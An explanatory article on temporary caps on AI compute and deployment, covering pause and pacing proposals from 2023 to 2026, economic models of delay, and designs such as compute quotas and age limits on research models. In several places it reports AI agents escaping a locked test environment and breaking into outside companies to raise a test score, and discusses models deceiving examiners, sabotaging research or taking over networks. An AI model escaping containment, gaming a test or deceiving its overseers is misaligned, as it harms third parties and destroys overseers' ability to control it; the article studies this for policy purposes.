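# Temporary caps on AI compute and deployment, and how they are relaxed

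## What a temporary cap is

A temporary cap on artificial intelligence is an upper limit that the people who set it intend to raise or remove later. It may limit the computing power that goes into an AI system, what the system can do, or how widely people may use it. The cap responds to a shortage, such as too few people who can audit the systems, safety methods that lag behind, or a power grid that cannot carry more data centres. Somebody has to work on ending the shortage while the cap holds, or the cap will be permanent in practice. Campaigners and researchers have proposed such caps since 2023. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, also called for a slowdown (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

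### Compute, training and inference

Many of the proposals limit computing power, or compute. The word can mean the hardware, which is the chips and the data centres around them, or the amount of calculation that a job takes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the amount of calculation to the distance that a car travels. The unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. A single chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years for a job of 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips, working in parallel with no loss of efficiency, would need less than twelve days.

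People compare numbers this large by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, reports that AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Models like GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, took about a hundred times as many, which puts them near 10^25. A threshold of 10^24 would therefore exempt AlphaFold 2 but cover GPT-4. Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, though, because AlphaFold 2 outperformed humans at its task with relatively little compute, and a specialised model with a dangerous skill could do so too. Heim and colleagues still favour compute as a lever, since large clusters of chips are hard to hide, easy to count and possible to withhold, and only a few firms can make the chips.

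Developers use compute to train a model, which means making or changing it, and then to run the finished model each time a user sends a request, which is called inference. A single request uses far less compute than the training run, but a popular model may handle requests from hundreds of millions of people, and the total can eventually exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. A limit on training therefore does not restrict the use of existing models. There is also no agreed measure of training compute. Most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long first pass over general data, but the European Union's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

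A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far, so the models that qualify change over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. According to Heim and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million between 2010 and 2023, doubling roughly every six months. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that gain since some base year. For language models, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that rate continued under a cap that held physical compute constant for three years, effective compute would still grow sixteenfold, so a cap set in FLOP would allow increasingly capable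 models unless someone lowered it.

### Cap, threshold, pause and staged release

A temporary cap works like an admission limit at a swimming pool that has room for two hundred people but only one lifeguard, who can watch fifty. The manager admits fifty people and turns away the rest, even strong swimmers. Lifeguards are the constraining capacity, the thing whose shortage justifies the cap, so a bigger pool would not help. The manager can admit a hundred people once a second lifeguard qualifies. The second lifeguard's qualification is the relaxation condition, the condition that raises the cap to its next level. If the manager instead announces that the limit will lapse on 1 July unless he renews it, he has written a sunset clause, and the limit could end while there is still only one lifeguard. The queue that forms at the gate corresponds to compute overhang in AI, the chips that pile up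 unused under a cap and that developers could use all at once when it ends.

A temporary cap on AI may be meant to last until there are enough auditors or enough electricity. It may also depend on progress in alignment methods (techniques for getting a model to pursue what people intend), security against theft, or verification (the means by which others can check that a developer or a country is keeping to the cap). Different groups develop these capacities at different speeds, and a cap tied to the wrong one will end too early or not at all.

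A compute threshold, like a cap, is often written as a number of FLOP, but a developer may cross it if it takes on extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a company may train and sell a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, but it must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act therefore regulates these models without capping their compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked, and California's SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed, also contained compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds in this way, as a filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny.

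A pause is a cap that sets some activity to zero and can let others continue. Its effect depends on which activity stops, and people who argue about "a pause" often have different ones in mind: all AI research, new training runs above a certain size, or one company's training for a few weeks.

In a staged release, a developer gives more people access to a system in steps and makes a check before each one, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-2 in 2019. The model already exists by this point. The developer's own staff may be using it every day, which is called internal deployment, and work on its successor may be continuing at full speed. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, also distinguished development from release in September 2026. In remarks that appear in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was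 unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Doing so would limit deployment but not development.

The word "pacing" entered the debate in 2026. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to a car that is already going 65 miles an hour. One way to cap AI at a set pace is a ceiling that rises at a fixed rate, for instance by doubling every year. Such a ceiling can be strict or have almost no effect, depending on how fast developers would have gone without it.

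### From the pause letter to the calls for pacing

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023, brought the idea to a wide public. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but did not ask them to stop other AI research. More than 31,000 people signed. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. They quoted a remark by OpenAI that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and wrote that this point had come.

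Under the letter's proposal, laboratories and outside experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Policymakers would speed up work on new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, auditing and certification, liability law and public funding for safety research. The letter gives no test for when enough of this would be in place, and no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". *Coordinated Pausing*, from later that year, proposes a scheme in which tests for dangerous capabilities would set off a pause. It makes a related criticism, that the calls for a moratorium had no link to such tests. Experts seem to have been open to the link. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

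The laboratories did not pause, but by November 2023 the demand had turned into legal text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presented a draft that Miotti had worked on with Akash Wasil. States that joined would prohibit developing, deploying, possessing or using AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Above a much lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security and third-party audits. Despite its name, the Moratorium Threshold is a cap, and only the Danger Threshold is a threshold in the sense used above. GPT-4's training compute was near 10^25 FLOP, so on a plain reading the draft would have banned a product already on sale.

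Under Miotti's draft, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the compute limits. He expected the limits to go down, because better algorithms would let developers build dangerous systems with less compute. The draft has much less detail on how the cap would end. A new international agency could lift it if there were "compelling evidence" that the agency could build and deploy human-level and superhuman AI safely, but the draft doesn't define compelling evidence or specify any steps between the full ban and its end. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, proposes that the United States and the United Kingdom adopt national compute caps immediately and that the first country to do so draft the treaty.

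In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on building AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The statement sets no date for lifting the ban, whereas the institute's 2023 letter set a minimum duration for a pause but no condition for ending it.

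In 2026 the demand came from inside the companies. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. He added that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around the new capabilities.

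A week later, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They argued that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that if they succeed, capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might then need to slow development to gain time. In their view, no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

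The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, blurred this distinction by reporting for CNN that they had urged the government to slow AI down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly noted that the text contains no call for a stop or a pause. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before any government took part.

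On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went beyond the letter and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. And the July break-in had convinced him that a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents might, within six to twelve months, take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

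- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

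Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which provides verification but sets no limits. The second and third steps set the limits, and no company can take them by itself. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman promised evaluators the same access and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

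Amodei also explained why he had thought little of a pause in 2023. In his view, alignment researchers could have done little with the extra time, because the models of that period were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. With the models of 2026, he believes, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. One can doubt his verdict on 2023, since regulators and auditors could have used the time even if alignment researchers could not. But asking how the time would be used is a good test of any temporary cap, because a delay helps only if people can use it to develop the capacity they lack.

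Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* is skeptical of the call. It points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are fighting for market dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, that commercial rivals rarely hold back, and that President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Amodei shares part of that last worry and wants any slowdown to be paired with restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such rivalry is a good reason to doubt that a voluntary cap would last, but the companies' motives don't determine whether a shortage of safety methods or auditors warrants a cap.

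Anyone writing or judging a temporary cap needs to know when a shortage is serious enough to justify one, how the cap should end, and what governments and companies can feasibly do within one year, within five, or only later. The letters and drafts so far only sketch answers to these questions.

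## Deciding whether a temporary cap is justified

The argument for a temporary cap has four premises:

- Some capacity, such as auditing or alignment methods, is too small for the AI that developers are about to build or release.
- Going ahead anyway risks harm that is serious and hard or impossible to undo.
- People can enlarge the capacity in the time that the cap gains.
- The delay costs less than the harm it prevents.

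All four conditions have to hold. If people can easily undo the harm, it is usually better to go ahead and correct mistakes as they arise. If the capacity can't grow, the choice is between a permanent ban and no cap. Few participants in the debate about pausing AI deny that AI could do serious harm. They mostly disagree about whether the extra time would be useful and whether it would justify the drawbacks of pausing, and there are now formal models of both questions.

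### Waiting to learn about a disaster

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models the adoption of a new technology when knowledge about its harms is scarce. Each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very damaging uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how productive the technology has become. The paper gives the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it is clear that they harm learning.

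Every year without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming. A planner who wants the most output, net of damage, should therefore move a sector to the new technology once

yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × loss if the sector is stuck.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser harms. They set λ at 5%, an expected wait of twenty years, and η at 50%. The product of the three is 0.5% a year.

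In the least dangerous sector, a disaster would cancel out everything the new technology produces. A stuck sector would then lose its old output for good, and at the paper's growth and discount rates that loss is worth fifty years of current output. Multiplying fifty by 0.5% gives 25% of a year's output. Even this sector should therefore wait, at the starting level of risk, until the new technology produces a quarter more than the old one. The required gain shrinks over time, since μ falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and to about 3% after forty.

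Acemoglu and Lensman ran the model with the old technology growing at 2% a year and the new one at either 2.6% or 3.8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. The faster case takes longer partly because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and partly because a few years of delay remove only a small share of the future gains when those gains are enormous. By their formula, the faster-growing technology gets its first users sooner, after roughly nine years instead of eighteen, but the most dangerous sectors adopt it much later. In sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth leads to more adoption.

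Private firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For instance, a social media platform might profit from AI disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. A uniform tax slows adoption in every sector but doesn't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman prefer a temporary cap on deployment by sector, which lets the safer sectors choose freely and keeps the new technology out of the dangerous ones until a set date. They prove that some cap of this kind always beats no regulation, as long as firms bear less than the full damage.

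The 40 or 60 years come from illustrative values for the arrival rate and the size of the damage (one to five times a sector's output), so they aren't a recommended length for a cap. The paper says its conclusions should be treated with caution. Its model also assumes that the technology keeps improving at a fixed rate however few people use it, so the model is an argument for holding back use in dangerous sectors and doesn't address whether to hold back training.

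### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harms equally fast whether one sector uses AI or all of them do. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the best speed of adoption depends heavily on this assumption. If regulators learn from real-world use, a delay keeps them from learning, and faster adoption is generally better because it reveals harms sooner. The case for speed is stronger if adoption can be reversed. Gans thus denies that a delay would build the missing capacity, at least when that capacity is knowledge. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, gives misinformation, the disruption of education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

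Who is right depends on the harm. Schools can't find out how chatbots affect learning unless some pupils use them, but OpenAI needed only a test to learn in July that its agents would break into other companies. Gans's own condition about reversibility also limits his argument. Trial and error is a poor way to learn about a disaster that can happen only once, which is the kind of harm most cap proposals address.

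The two sides are closer on policy than on theory. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early use may speed up learning, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion. In their model, a tax equal to the expected damage doesn't work because developers and regulators hold different beliefs about risk and regulators can't observe what developers expect. The regulator instead chooses between immediate release and a contained trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it. If the problem is a lack of knowledge, then a cap that permits limited use is better than a pause.

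### The price of waiting

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) disputes the premise that delay does little harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. His calculation counts only the interests of people now alive.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it, and another 1,400 if all goes well, because medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. This cut-off depends almost entirely on the assumption about medicine. If success added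 only twenty years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

The more useful model allows for waiting. Safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, but people go on dying in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the following delays as best for life expectancy:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
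|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when safety research is progressing at a moderate rate. Waiting is mostly pointless when the research is making almost no progress, and a short wait is enough when it is going very well. Even the long delays end at risks that many people would find shocking. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the launch date given by the formula behind the table comes when the risk is still about 19%.

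Some of these results depend heavily on how people value future life. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, discounting future life-years by 3% a year changes the best policy from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. With safety progress of 50% a year, the best delay stays between three and four years under all of these assumptions. A decision-maker would learn more from a good estimate of how fast safety is improving than from further argument about the starting risk.

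The model also overstates the harm of a short wait. Bostrom gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. The actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because most people are not close to the end of their lives. When the remaining risk is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile in his model if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points, but at the actual death rate half a point is enough.

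Leaving out future generations matters even more. Suppose one cares only about humanity's survival, and that dangers other than AI have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year (a figure chosen for illustration). The same formula then gives a wait of about 38 years, instead of the 9.4 years in the table. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also weighs background dangers against the risk of launching. It suggests that a risk of a few percent, still far below 19%, could be a rational gamble for humanity.

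Bostrom's conclusions about when to wait are more useful for designing a cap than his conclusions about how long to wait. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. Once a company has built AGI but not yet deployed it, researchers can study it directly and use it to help with their work. He assumes that the risk then falls by 70% a year for nearly four months, by 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months for a starting risk of 20%, and 1.3 years for a starting risk of 50%. At a 20% starting risk, a planner who could also control the speed of development would follow what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", building AGI at once instead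 of in five years and then pausing for 1.3 years.

It supports capping deployment late and leaving development alone until then. This case depends on the burst of safety progress, which he finds plausible but nobody has measured. It also depends on the undeployed system being safe to keep and study, because in the model the catastrophe happens at launch. The July break-in is a reason to doubt that the system would be safe before launch, since those agents did their damage during a test.

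In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. One commenter on the paper predicted that people would quote its calculation loosely as support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the focus on existing people as the correct view, all things considered, and that he was isolating one part of a complicated ethical question. That seems a reasonable way to use the paper. It estimates what existing people would lose by waiting, and anyone who proposes a long cap ought to say why the time is worth that loss.

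### The practical objections

In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who all considered AI dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that they still disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the plain six-month pause proposed in that year's open letter, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people expected companies to spend more than six months preparing for their next big training run anyway, so the pause would leave everyone roughly where they had started, or worse off because of compute overhang.

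One group of participants preferred what the overview calls a surgical pause. It would begin just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have strong models to experiment on, and last as long as the careful developers' lead over the others. If China were two years behind, the pause could run for just under two years. The leading company could even pause alone, using up its own lead. But people may not recognise when to start the pause, and may not know how large the lead is.

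David Manheim, another participant, wanted an AI regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. It would quickly approve small models and trivial new uses, and examine frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or spreading copies of themselves. The pause would have to last only until the agency existed. This is the best answer to the complaint that a pause achieves little, because it would leave a working regulator in place. A regulator may be too cautious, though. *Pause For Thought* accepts that approved drugs are mostly safe and effective, but blames the slow and costly approval process for many deaths. Participants who expected AI to deceive its examiners, or to be dangerous even under examination, doubted that a regulator would be enough and leaned towards a total stop.

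Another objection is that a cap helps rivals. It slows only those who comply, and the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to comply. Bostrom adds that the work may continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries, and that an exemption for national security could shift it to the military. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026, responds that much of China's progress depends on American work. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms discovered in the United States, so an American slowdown would slow them too. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and points out that the United States could speed up again if it were about to fall behind. It also doubts that racing protects the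 lead, since American companies can't yet keep a determined state from stealing their models. These arguments make a decent case for a national cap of up to about a year, but a longer cap would require rivals to join.

The last objection is that people lose the benefits of AI while they wait. How much they lose depends on what the cap covers. A cap on training new frontier models need not affect today's models or specialised systems such as AlphaFold 2. If such systems led to better medicine, people would lose less by waiting. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, where AGI is available immediately and carries a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fall sharply without AGI. Those who lose from a delay are disproportionately old, sick or poor, and Bostrom argues that they should generally want an earlier launch. He also warns that a brief moratorium may become permanent,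 because the people in charge will seldom be very old or very ill and can always find a reason to wait a little longer, which is a good reason to decide how a cap will end before it begins.

The size of the benefit is the biggest unknown. In an example from AI Futures Project, AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and enforced risk limits cut this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the numbers only as an illustration. But if a year or two of delay reduced the risk by 35 percentage points, it would pass Bostrom's test many times over, even if only people now alive counted. Much of the dispute between those who want a cap and those who worry about its downsides is over how much safety improves with more time, and there is very little evidence on that.

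### When to begin

The AI Futures Project defines a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up using AI. The team is confident that a strong slowdown ("aggressive pacing") would be good from about then on. After that point, AI can do much of the work of improving AI, and there may be little time between one dangerous ability and the next. Team members' median forecasts for the milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and each member is very unsure.

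They disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing today. Some think it would clearly be good in expectation, while others rate it as neutral or weakly good. They disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Someone who expects Automated Coder next year has little reason to wait for it. None of them has said that starting immediately would do harm, and they all want to try moderate pacing now so that institutions learn how it works.

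There are good arguments both for and against an early cap. An early cap mostly adds time before AI can automate research. If most of the danger comes after that point, most of the extra time comes before it is needed. An early cap could also use up some of the lead over China. Bostrom also worries that if a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they will be less willing to pause when it matters.

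Supporters of an early cap can answer that a government that plans to impose one later may change its mind. By the time everyone agrees that AI has automated coding, it may also have passed more dangerous milestones. Starting early also sets a precedent and gives regulators practice. It might not even shrink the lead if companies use the time to improve their security and stop the theft of their best models.

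When a cap is useful, and how strict it should be, depends partly on which capacity is short. Regulators, auditors and verification experts can build skills and institutions using today's models, and some of that work takes years, so a light cap can help them early. Alignment researchers gain most from strong models, as Amodei argued about the pause proposed in 2023, so a strict cap is more useful to them later. A sensible compromise is to begin with a mild cap and agree in advance on the milestone at which it tightens. The agreement also has to specify who decides that AI has reached the milestone, or the dispute over when to start will return just as the cap is due to tighten.

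### A test for decision-makers

Someone who has to approve or reject a proposed cap can put these questions to its authors:

1. Which capacity is short, and by how much? "Safety" is too vague. "Auditors can examine four models a year and companies plan to release ten" is an answer.
2. What happens if developers go ahead anyway, and could anyone undo it? If the harm is reversible, try extra duties or small trials before a cap.
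3. Who will enlarge the capacity, with what money, and can they finish in the time gained? A six-month pause is of little use for building an agency that takes three years to set up.
4. Does enlarging it require the activity that the cap would stop? If so, the cap must leave room for some of that activity.
5. How much does each year of delay reduce the risk, and what does it cost? Where the danger is a catastrophe that would kill everyone and the cost is lives that AI might have saved, Bostrom's model suggests a minimum of roughly half a point to two points a year at a remaining risk of 20%.
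6. Who is outside the cap, and how soon would they catch up? Time beyond that point doesn't count unless they join.

If those proposing a cap cannot answer the third question, the cap should not go ahead in that form, however serious the danger, because nothing would have changed when it ended. The fifth question can only be answered roughly at present, and rough answers justify a shorter cap with an early review more easily than a long one.

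## Choosing what to limit

People set a temporary cap to prevent harm, but they can't measure harm before it happens, so they have to limit something that tends to rise with it. A developer buys chips, divides them between customers and research, trains a model, and then uses that model to help build the next one. A cap can apply at any of these steps, or to an estimate of the danger. Chips are easy to count, but the same chips can run a harmless chatbot or train a dangerous model. An estimate of danger is much more closely related to the harm people want to prevent, but it is also much easier to dispute.

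### Compute per training run

Miotti's draft treaty limits the number of FLOP in a single training run. Inspectors can estimate that number by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time, and the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Such a cap slows the growth of individual runs, but it does not restrict existing models, smaller experiments, or the compute used to run finished models.

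This means the cap places little burden on customers but is fairly easy to get around. A company can split a large job into several runs that each stay under the limit, train a small model on the outputs of a bigger one, or get better performance from a model after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, known as scaffolding. The abilities and risks of these systems increasingly depend on the scaffolding and on the compute that runs them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules based on training compute may quickly go out of date, and that a regulator may find it hard to keep updating them.

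A limit on FLOP also does nothing about algorithmic progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute better rather than using more of it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. They are writing about regulation in general, but the idea also applies to caps. If a limit covers everything a company does with its chips, the company gains nothing by splitting one job into smaller ones.

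### The production of chips

A government could also limit the production of chips that can train frontier models. AI Futures Project lists compute supply as a possible target and suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the US president direct private industry, to control it. Inspectors would count chips as they left a small number of factories.

A cap on new chips slows everything that needs them, including services that nobody considers dangerous, unless factories can make chips that only run finished models. It also takes effect slowly, because it doesn't restrict existing chips. A company that uses 30% of its compute for research could more than triple that amount without buying any chips, by taking compute from customers. Companies could also stockpile chips before the cap begins, buy them from a country outside it, or hide data centres from inspectors.

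The main advantage of a production cap is that it helps prevent compute overhang, the build-up of compute while limits are in place. AI Futures Project worries that this "dry tinder" could fuel a very fast takeoff (a rapid rise in AI capability once AI does most AI research) if an international agreement collapsed. Capping production is therefore better suited to a limit that has to last for many years than to one that has to work quickly.

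### The share of compute that goes to research

AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals would have the US government start with a pause, the easiest rule to enforce. The government would then choose between quotas for how companies use their compute and an age limit on the models that help with research. The last step would be a ceiling on risk, which the group considers the best system but the hardest to run well.

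During the pause, companies could use their chips only to run inference for outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. They could keep earning money but could not train new models. Auditing would be simple because any other use would be a violation. Companies could still prepare, for instance by generating training data before the pause starts, and their engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

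The rule would also stop most of a company's own safety research, because that research needs compute. If the pause can't end until safety methods improve, a long pause would delay the research needed to end it. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some compute for safety research even during the pause, but thinks auditors would struggle to distinguish it from capabilities research. It treats the pause as a stopgap until a rule that allows some training is ready.

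The quotas are more permissive. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers, and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes or for outside safety nonprofits. That would leave up to 5% for making models more capable.

AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their safety research, which gets around the problem of telling it apart from capabilities research. A company would have little reason to use its safety allocation to improve its models, because it would pay for all of the compute and then share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published its code and results. However, a company may keep its best production code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which makes the experiments less relevant. The group would therefore let companies withhold some details, such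 as a model's architecture. It would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it to 25% once the arrangement seemed to produce safety results without much capabilities progress.

In its modelling, the group assumes that the safety research would also help capabilities, as much as another 5% of compute would, for a total of 10%. For a company that now uses 40% of its compute for capabilities research (an invented figure), that would be a cut to a quarter of the current level. But if the company's total compute doubled every year, 10% of its compute in two years would equal 40% of its compute today. A percentage limit therefore allows more compute as the company adds chips. AI Futures Project recommends that the government measure what the companies' internal models can do and adjust the percentages accordingly.

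The obvious way for a company to cheat is to have a customer do the research. An outside firm could use the company's models to generate training data and sell it back, or the company could train on records of its customers' requests. The proposal bans both. Auditors would also have to check that customers are genuine, since a company could sell cheap inference to a friendly laboratory. They would need wide access, which companies may not give. thezvi reports that companies have not fully given outside evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

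The quotas also push compute towards deployment. That is harmless if the danger lies in building the next model, but a rule that requires 70% or 100% of compute to serve customers could increase the danger if it comes from people misusing the current one.

AI Futures Project is also wary of fixed percentages because most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak, before that time is most useful.

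### The use of new models in AI research

The alternative to quotas is to limit AI's part in building its successors. Under AI Futures Project's rule, companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could train models of any size and sell them immediately, and human researchers could carry on as before. In the group's modelling, progress under this rule is faster than under the quotas at low levels of capability and slower at high ones, which is closer to what the group wants.

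The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get new models before the company's researchers could use them, so outsiders could see what was coming. At present, a company can use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows about it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a shorter wait as one part of a law for frontier developers. The essay appeared on 30 November and sets out five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, describes them in more detail:

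- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed outside testers examine the models and can block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access, much as supervisors do in banks.
- A speed limit on AI-built AI requires companies to wait before they use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
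- Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security haven't kept up.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He wants to rule out what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding, but he rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that critics find his proposals too weak, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

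Anthropic has begun a much shorter version on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security work from the first day. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and says it may grow.

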